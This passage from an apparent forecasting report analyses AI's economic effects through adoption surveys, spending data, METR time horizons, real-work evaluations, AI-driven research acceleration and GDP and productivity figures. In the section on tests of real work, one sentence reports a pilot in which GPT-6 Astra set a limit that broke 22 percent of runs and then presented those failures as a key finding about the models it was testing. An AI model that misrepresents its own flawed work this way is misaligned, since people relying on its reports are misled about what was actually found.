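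Time saved came to 2.17 percent of all hours, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. That equals about 34 percent of the assisted hours. With the measured values, the example becomes:

0.392 × 0.161 × 0.344 = 0.0217, or about 2.2 percent of all working time

Anyone who put 6.3 percent in the middle would count the non-users twice and get less than half of the right answer.

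If workers used all of the saved time for equally productive work, and labor earns about 60 percent of income, output would be about 1.3 percent higher than without AI. That is the total gain since the technology appeared. Growth depends on how fast the share of hours saved increases. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, it rose from 1.81 to 2.17 percent, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to growth. To add 3 points, the share would have to rise by about 5 points a year, or 14 times as fast.

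These estimates of time saved could be too high or too low. The researchers ask each user how many extra hours the week's work would have taken without AI, which people can easily misjudge. Users may also spend the saved time on something other than work. The estimates could be too low because the top answer is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer whose AI agents did several days' work last week gives the same answer as someone who saved five hours. The survey is therefore least informative about the heaviest users, who matter most to the rapid transformation view.

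Figures for single industries or occupations are much less reliable. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) report that the share of scientists' work hours assisted by AI rose from 3.9 percent to 12.7 percent in three quarters, then fell to 10.1 percent. Swings that large probably reflect the small number of scientists in the sample. For this reason, Poleg, who charts the industry series on his site, averages three quarters. He finds that savings are greatest in work that consists mostly of handling information.

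### What payments show

Card payment records don't depend on people remembering their hours correctly. Ramp, which provides companies with payment cards, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay for AI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by the company's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports that the share reached 56.8 percent in October 2026. When the St. Louis Fed added the index to its data site, FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) described the September figure as more than half of "all businesses." However, the index covers only Ramp's customers, more than 85,000 firms that probably lean toward technology, so it can overstate adoption. It can also understate adoption because it misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

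Ramp's data are more useful for measuring how much firms spend. The median customer paid $16.32 per employee in October, about 0.2 percent of a $7,000 monthly salary. A typical firm in the top 1 percent paid $10,200 per employee, more than that salary. That top 1 percent, mostly technology, finance and technical firms with venture capital backing, accounts for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams made up 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

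Total AI spending rose by only 1.65 percent in October, but usage may have grown much faster, because the average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge, fell 21 percent in a month. If the whole bill had been for tokens, customers would have used about 29 percent more of them. Some of the price drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models, which would make spending an even poorer guide to how much work AI is doing.

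Ramp's data also bear on the top rung, where AI agents work by themselves. If agents were doing a growing share of work this way, use would spread more evenly over the week. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) shows that businesses' token use stays steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, as their other card spending does. This is decent evidence that people still start most of the work, but weaker evidence about how closely they supervise it, since an agent started on Tuesday may run all night without help.

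Other evidence suggests that few firms are on the top rung. In the Census supplement, 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. A February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees found limited evidence that AI had fundamentally changed how organizations work.

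### What AI companies' own data show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft classify millions of conversations by the kind of work involved. No survey can match that detail, but the companies see only their own customers. They usually don't know a customer's job, so a lawyer editing a contract looks much the same as a student editing an essay.

Bick and colleagues compared three sets of company data with their survey. More than 15 percent of OpenAI's conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task in the official job descriptions of only 2.4 percent of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46 to 61 percent of use in the company data but 22 percent in the survey. The four sources agreed poorly, with every correlation below 0.4.

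Company data therefore show what people do with a chatbot, but they are a poor basis for ranking occupations. They also exclude people who don't use AI, so they can't yield an adoption rate. The companies choose what to publish and have products to sell.

### Sector-specific or economy-wide?

If AI were changing only some sectors, adoption would be high and flat in information and finance and low elsewhere. If it were spreading through the whole economy, the lagging sectors would be catching up, and their hours of AI use and spending on AI would be growing along with the number of users.

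| Measure | Sector-specific pattern | Economy-wide pattern | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | High and flat in information and finance, low elsewhere | Lagging sectors catch up | No significant change in the leaders from December to May, while the national rate rose |
| Hours | Savings stay in office occupations | Savings grow in shops, care and construction | 2.2% of all hours, highest in information work |
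| Spending | A few technology firms pay most of the bill | The median firm's bill grows quickly | 1% of Ramp's customers supply 80% of revenue |
| Way of working | AI helps with separate tasks | Firms rebuild whole processes | Two-thirds of adopters only assist existing tasks |

Adoption in the first row looks increasingly economy-wide. Among the five large industries Allen examined, workers' use of AI grew fastest in manufacturing, by 58 percent in the year to November 2025, compared with around 30 percent in finance and professional services. Health care firms were 2.9 points ahead of the national average when the Census series began, but by the summer of 2026 that lead had shrunk to 1.8 points.

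The other rows still look sector-specific, and they matter more because they are closer to output. Carollo and colleagues likewise judge that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The clearest exception is customer support, which rose from 0.8 percent of classified spending in Ramp's data in June to 13.3 percent in October. Part of that increase reflects a fall in engineering spending, but support staff work in nearly every industry, so continued growth would be early evidence of the economy-wide pattern.

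## Reading capability trends

The running question also depends on what AI will be able to do by about 2029, which is hard to judge from current adoption figures. Researchers measure AI's abilities using sets of test problems, tasks they have timed people doing, and real work that experts grade.

### Why benchmark scores run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Most quoted evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks because they are cheap to run, but a benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of its problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzles), and 100 percent on ExploitBench (hacking). These scores leave little or no room to measure whether the next model is better.

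Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it, above the earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The index ranks models well, but its points have no natural unit, so nobody can say how much more work a model scoring 174 can do than one scoring 150.

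Benchmarks also cover a narrow part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7 percent of benchmarking effort goes to topics such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations hold 3.5 percent of US jobs. Computers can check proofs and programs automatically, which makes such tasks easy to test and to train on. Epoch AI found a speed-up in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Forecasters can therefore learn a good deal about programming from a new coding record, but little about jobs such as nursing.

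Tests in which a model operates ordinary office software are closer to most jobs. OpenAI reports that on one such test, OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent and took roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took roughly 75 minutes. For a firm deciding whether to use the system, the shorter time may matter more than the higher score.

### Time horizons

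METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. So a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, since it usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

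A 50 percent success rate can combine tasks a model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group could already hand them over to the model.

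Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, five times that of GPT-5, which came out six months earlier. The estimate is rough because METR had few tasks that long. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make. Having two specialists do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

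METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check stayed exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

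### Extrapolating to one working month

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, or 167 hours a month. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour horizon takes 3.8 doublings (167/12 ≈ 13.9 ≈ 2^3.8). The table counts forward from early February 2026.

| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 130.8 days (trend since 2023) | 497 days | June 2027 |
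| 196.5 days (trend since 2019) | 747 days | February 2028 |

The dates are not very sensitive to the starting value. If the true horizon in February was 6 hours or 24 hours, each date moves by one doubling, or about four to six months. Both dates are well before the end of 2029, the deadline in the running question for AI that can do nearly all office work. If a one-month horizon were equivalent to that ability, the chance of it arriving in time would be high.

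### What the extrapolation leaves out

A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon. METR does not publish a horizon for 99 percent success, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks. It expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, but the horizon would be much shorter.

**Checking costs.** Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, the AI's attempt costs almost nothing, and someone must check it. If the check finds a failure, the person does the task from scratch. Then:

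expected human time = checking time + chance of failure × 8 hours

| Chance that the AI succeeds | One hour of checking | Four hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours (saves 38%) | 8 hours (saves nothing) |
| 90% | 1.8 hours (saves 78%) | 4.8 hours (saves 40%) |

Starting from the worst case, making the work easier to check helps about as much as making the AI much more reliable. This partly explains why programming changed first, since automatic tests can do much of the checking. The example assumes the checker catches every error, which favors AI.

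The professionals METR timed came to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. A one-month horizon therefore means a month of a newcomer's work, which someone who already knew the project would finish faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

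METR's tasks include no lifting, nursing or selling. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind. If it improved at the same rate, it would reach a one-month horizon 2.4 years later on the faster trend, in late 2029. On the slower trend it would take 3.6 years longer, until the second half of 2031, which is too late for the running question.

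Horizons are growing much faster than models are speeding up ordinary work. A horizon that doubles every 130.8 days grows about sevenfold in a year. In Merali's experiment, a year of model progress cut task times by only 8 percent, and training with ten times as much computing power cut them by 6.3 percent.

### Tests on real work

In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them on the checklist Epoch uses for employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return any answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about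 the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. But two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

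Work that is 82 percent right can still save time, but a person has to find and fix the other 18 percent. People save more time when a model is good enough that they can stop checking its work. Epoch has already reached that point with simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right the first time, and has partly automated making them. These gains come one task at a time, so average scores could rise for a year with little economic effect before a large effect follows quickly.

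The table sets Epoch's result beside three other tests of realistic work.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Work good enough for an Epoch employee | No task passed, average score 82% |
| ORGWorld | Completing a simulated nine-hour workday | 69.6% of workdays |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A code change that the project's maintainer would accept | 49.1% |
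| Remote Labor Index | A finished freelance project of professional quality | 2.5% of projects (2025 models) |

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the first three records. The ORGWorld figures come from EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), which reports that 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20 percent of the days. Most firms using a cheaper model would get results far below the record. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and the 49.1 percent comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2. FrontierCode 2.0 is harder than passing automatic checks because a model can solve a coding problem and still write a change that the project's maintainers would refuse.

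The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a market test because it consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. A comment under Hong and colleagues' article gives the 2.5 percent completion rate, along with 1.7 percent for GPT-5. According to the same comment, 45.6 percent of the failures were below professional standard and another 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed. Those models are more than a year old, so their results are a poor guide to the end of 2026. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, writes that AI now completes entire remote-work projects unassisted. AI already completed a few projects when the rate was 2.5 percent, so a forecaster needs to know what share it completes now.

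OpenAI's GDPval also grades finished work, such as reports and presentations. It has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, all mainly office jobs in large sectors. Wan and colleagues note that these are less than 5 percent of US occupations and estimate that the tasks cost more than $500,000 to produce. Their cheaper alternative covers all 1,016 occupations in the Labor Department's database. They had a language model play a worker using a chatbot and estimated the time saved at each step. They estimate that AI could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 percent of occupations. But people rarely use Claude for 79 percent of the tasks with large predicted savings. The main obstacles, besides the need for physical work, were privacy rules and company software that a chatbot cannot access.

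The 47 percent figure is uncertain because an AI model estimated the times. The unused potential is more informative, and it is consistent with the worker surveys, in which many people do by hand what their colleagues do with AI. Some barriers to using AI, such as privacy rules, would remain even if models improved.

### From faster coding to more software

AI is most capable at programming, so programming is the best place to see how far faster work leads to more output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

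The result shows that AI can double this measure without an obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about the value of the extra code, because developers with a target for pull requests can meet it by splitting one change into two, and a firm can accept a change that no customer notices.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

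These numbers fit the arithmetic of weak links. If coding activity becomes 2.8 times as high while the rest of the work stays the same, and σ is 0.5, releases rise by 30 percent when coding makes up a share *s* of the cost of a release such that:

1/1.3 = *s*/2.8 + (1 − *s*)

That gives *s* = 0.36. The other 64 percent would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. If so, even free and instant coding would multiply releases by only 1/0.64, an increase of about 56 percent. The calculation is rough, since 180 percent is the top of a range and some of the extra activity may have been of little use. But it shows why a sevenfold increase in what AI can code could produce a much smaller increase in software.

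Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so producing 30 percent more of it would give GDP a one-time increase of about 0.6 percent, or less if customers valued the extra releases less than the old ones.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research helps predict how quickly all later models will arrive, whereas a better benchmark score describes one model. The case for explosive growth depends mainly on this feedback from AI to AI research.

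The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. They judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

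The estimate is less firm than the headline. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's range:

- 1.9 times the earlier pace on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8
- between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other ways of analyzing the data
- 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers

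Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the 1.9 more trustworthy. Outsiders cannot determine whether either explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

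Anthropic's own statements have moved in the same direction. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not what it has observed from current ones.

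The companies also measure how much research their systems do. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, but Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents log 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. That figure counts effort, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end raises it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives a better measure, the share of tasks that agents complete unaided. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that share at 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

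Surveys in which staff estimate their own speed-up deserve the least weight. METR (2026) criticized a survey Anthropic used in February for its small sample and question framing, and noted that earlier research had found people's answers to similar surveys poorly calibrated. Experiments give better evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But this was a pilot on a single task, whose result a computer can time.

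Tadepalli complains that developers report different statistics and that there is no agreed standard measure. The most useful missing number is how fast the cost of running AI falls for the same work. Knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together.

### How much faster researchers must be

If AI progress has doubled in speed, the researchers behind it must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose better software and more computing power each used to supply half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software progress must triple for the total to double, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3.

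Software progress needs both researchers and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling progress with the same computers takes nine times (3²) as much research labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She settles on about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software progress must be 1.8 times as fast, and researchers must work about 3.2 times as fast. The result also assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers. If they cannot, no amount of extra labor would produce the measured acceleration, so something else must explain part of it.

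Cotra argues that the loop of AI speeding up AI research could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But by the same reasoning, making researchers ten times faster only doubles the pace of AI progress, and that is in the industry where AI helps most. Other industries would have to go through slower steps to turn better AI into output.

The acceleration would also bring forward the horizon dates. If horizons had grown 1.9 times as fast as the trend since 2023, they would have reached one working month in late October 2026. METR could not have confirmed this with its older set of tasks, and Epoch's November results show that reaching that horizon would not by itself mean AI could replace an office worker.

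### How to weigh capability evidence

Very capable AI is necessary but not sufficient for rapid transformation. A stall in AI's abilities is therefore strong evidence against rapid transformation, while continued progress is weaker evidence for it.

The illustrative numbers used to split the running question into two parts were a 40 percent chance of the capability, a 10 percent chance of growth with it, and a 1 percent chance of growth without it. Together they put the chance of growth at 4.6 percent. That would rise to 10 percent if the capability became certain and fall to 1 percent if it became impossible. To get above 10 percent, a forecaster needs evidence about how the economy would respond, which no capability test can provide.

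A single year of evidence works the same way. Suppose progress has a 95 percent chance of continuing at its recent pace next year if the answer to the running question is yes, and a 75 percent chance if it is no. Continued progress is then 0.95/0.75, or 1.27, times as likely under a yes, and this likelihood ratio would raise the current 7 percent probability of a yes to 8.7 percent. A stall would be five times as likely under a no (0.25 against 0.05) and would cut the probability from 7 percent to 1.5 percent.

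A benchmark that levels off at 99 percent does not show that AI progress has stalled, because it can no longer measure improvement. One disappointing release may reflect problems at one company more than a slowdown across the field. A stall would be a year in which models did not handle longer tasks, score better on real work or get cheaper, even though companies kept buying more computing power, and this did not happen in 2026.

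A forecaster should not count every benchmark record as separate evidence. A dozen coding and mathematics benchmarks that rise together are roughly one observation, because the same training methods drive them all. The speed-up at Anthropic deserves more weight, because the rapid view nearly depends on it and the gradual view does not. Since METR's report, it has been hard to doubt that the research loop has started, but it is still unclear how far the loop will run and how soon it will matter outside AI companies.

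The most informative progress would be on the things the gradual view expects to stay difficult. If firms stopped checking AI's work in insurance or accounting, or if a model took on a job that depends on years of knowing a company, we would learn more about growth by 2031 than from another doubling of the time horizon.

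## Reading output, productivity and job figures

The running question resolves based on GDP, but a fast quarter doesn't necessarily support the rapid view, because building data centers also raises GDP. A forecaster has to separate the effect of building AI from the effect of using it before reading much into growth figures.

### Splitting growth into building and using

The split is simple to state:

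GDP growth = building AI + using AI + everything else

The contribution of building AI to GDP growth is what AI investment adds minus what imports of AI equipment subtract. Any kind of spending contributes roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 46 percent in the third quarter of 2025. But it added only 0.34 percentage points to GDP growth, according to BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* (2026), because computers made up about 0.7 percent of GDP.

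The national accounts have no line for the effect of using AI. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, but an insurer's subscription is an intermediate input, something a firm uses up in making its own product. It raises GDP only if it leads to more output. Economists therefore have to estimate the effect of using AI from productivity figures or surveys of workers.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) offer a way to calculate how much the AI buildout adds to output. They add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtract part of net computer imports, leaving out the rest because households buy some of those computers. The total swings widely from quarter to quarter. It can also include spending unrelated to AI, since software investment covers payroll programs and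 new power lines also serve factories.

In 2025, investment in information processing equipment added 0.37 percentage points to GDP growth of about 2.1 percent, up from 0.09 points in 2024, according to BEA. Imports offset nearly all of the contribution from computers. Final sales of computers, a BEA series that subtracts imports, added 0.01 points. Including software gives a larger number, because American firms buy most of their software at home. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that technology investment added more than 1 point to growth in the first quarter before subtracting imports and almost 0.3 points after subtracting them. In the next two quarters it added 0.6 and 0.2 points after subtracting imports. The three quarters average about 0.4 points, which includes a lot of software unrelated to AI. Building AI probably added between 0 and 0.4 points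 to growth in 2025.

Furman calculated at the time that information processing equipment and software supplied 92 percent of the growth in demand in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. After imports are subtracted, Carpinelli and colleagues' figures come to a little over a quarter of GDP growth as BEA then measured it.

### The third quarter of 2026

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while AI spending rose rapidly. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports that, in BEA's first estimate, investment in computers grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage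 Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment had subtracted about 1.5 points, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The table also includes the 0.2 points a year implied by workers' reports of how much time AI saves them.

| Part of growth, third quarter of 2026 | Percentage points |
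|---|---|
| AI investment | +1.3 |
| Imported AI equipment | −1.5 |
| Using AI | +0.2 |
| Everything else | +4.3 |
| Total | 4.3 |

The two estimates for building come from different analysts, who may have defined AI differently, so from their small negative sum we can conclude only that building added close to nothing. The economist Menzie Chinn reached a similar result in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), where the contributions of AI investment and AI imports are about equal in size. The true figure could be somewhat higher because these estimates of AI investment leave out chips that companies had imported but not yet installed, which count as inventories. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), Chinn's colleague James Hamilton attributes most of the pickup in growth from the second quarter to inventories.

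If companies had bought no imported chips, the matching investment would have disappeared too, and US growth would have been about the same. Kommersant's headline is therefore wrong that the imports lowered growth by 1.5 points.

"Everything else" includes some indirect effects of AI. Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that consumer spending grew at a 3.8 percent rate in the first estimate, although total wages had risen only 0.6 percent after inflation over the year. Baker thinks richer households were spending their stock market gains. But the AI boom also displaces other activity. Builders of offices and factories have trouble finding workers, and investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since early 2025. The rest of the quarter's growth had little to do with AI. Military spending, for instance, grew at an 11.7 percent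 rate because of the war with Iran.

Carpinelli and colleagues also expected sales of AI services to add to GDP. They calculated that a rack of AI chips cost about $4.5 million to install and rented for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a busy data center would recover its cost in about a year. Sales of AI services could then soon add as much to GDP as the investment had. That calculation assumes that the chips are fully used and rented at list prices, and that most of the output goes to final buyers. The AI industry's revenue is still well below its annual investment, and many of its customers are firms, whose purchases add to GDP only through what those firms produce.

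### What the productivity statistics show

Official labor productivity figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and nonprofits. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026), published on December 8. The preliminary figure published a month earlier was 2.1 percent.

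Yearly productivity gains have varied considerably. BLS's *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2025, Preliminary* (2026) put the gain at 1.9 percent. BLS then reported 2.8 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 2.2 percent for the second quarter of 2026. It has since revised the earlier figures. In November, BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put 2.1 percent at the low end of the range for the past two years, which could not be true if the 1.9 percent figure still stood.

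Quarterly rates are a worse guide. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which BLS calls the highest since 2020. BLS initially reported the same rate for the third quarter of 2025, so later revisions must have lowered that figure, which weakens any claim that it marked the start of an AI boom.

Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year. That is well above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but it is roughly a return to the average since 1947, which is 2.2 percent.

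Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues consider AI's effect on productivity small so far and think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. The timing supports their view. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* traces the acceleration to the beginning of 2023. In September of that year, only 3.7 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, as Tabarrok notes. The time savings that workers report are also too small to explain the increase. Productivity growth has risen by about 0.8 percentage points since the previous cycle, while those savings would explain about 0.2 points in the latest year and much less in 2023. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter, but one quarter would not change the argument about timing.

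They do find one economy-wide effect already visible. Demand from data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs, and software prices have also risen, by enough to lift overall inflation. Baker reports that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter.

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the gap has not clearly widened since the technology appeared.

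### How long a real rise would take to show

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a real improvement could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose that annual growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, roughly its spread over the past two decades. The average over *n* years then has a standard error of 1.4/√*n*. A common rule is to treat a change as real when it is at least two standard errors, so a one-point rise in the trend stands out when:

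1 = 2 × 1.4/√*n*, which gives *n* = 2.8² = 7.8, or about eight years

After eight years, the chance of detecting the rise is still only 50%, because random variation will leave the measured average below the threshold of 2 standard errors half the time. For an 80% chance, the rise has to equal 2.84 standard errors.

| True rise in yearly growth | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for a four-in-five chance |
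|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 16 |
| 2 points | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 |

These figures assume that the old trend is known exactly. If a forecaster has to estimate it from the 12 years before the change, the wait grows from eight years to about 23. Comparing exposed industries with unexposed ones should shorten it, because recessions and recoveries affect both.

The table shows why the two sides can draw such different conclusions from the same statistics, which have changed little so far. A gain of one point a year, the upper end of an ordinary general-purpose technology's effect, could have begun in 2024 and still be impossible to demonstrate. The 3-point gain needed for a yes on the running question would be unlikely to go unnoticed for more than two years.

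The latest yearly gain, 2.4 percent, is almost exactly as likely if the trend is 3 percent as if it is 2 percent, so it gives little evidence for or against a one-point rise. It is about five times as likely under a 2 percent trend as under a 5 percent trend. This is still weak evidence against a rapid transformation, because most people who expect one think the surge will come later. If the chance of statistics this unremarkable in 2026 is 85 percent given an eventual yes and 95 percent given a no, the 7 percent probability falls only to about 6.3 percent.

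### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that official figures can systematically miss gains. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on retraining, new procedures and reorganization. Most of that work has lasting value, but statisticians do not count it as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees make $10 million worth of goods a year, and then ten of them spend a year redesigning everyone else's jobs. Output falls to $9 million with the same hours, so measured productivity drops 10 percent. When the redesign is finished, all 100 go back to making goods and produce $12 million worth. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although the real improvement over the old way is 20 percent. The statistics first understate progress and later overstate it, which gives the productivity line its J shape.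 Applying this to computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level.

The idea is plausible, but in its loose form nothing could refute it, because weak productivity counts as the dip and strong productivity as the recovery. Today's figures show no dip, so a defender has to say that growth would have been even higher if reorganizing had not held it back.

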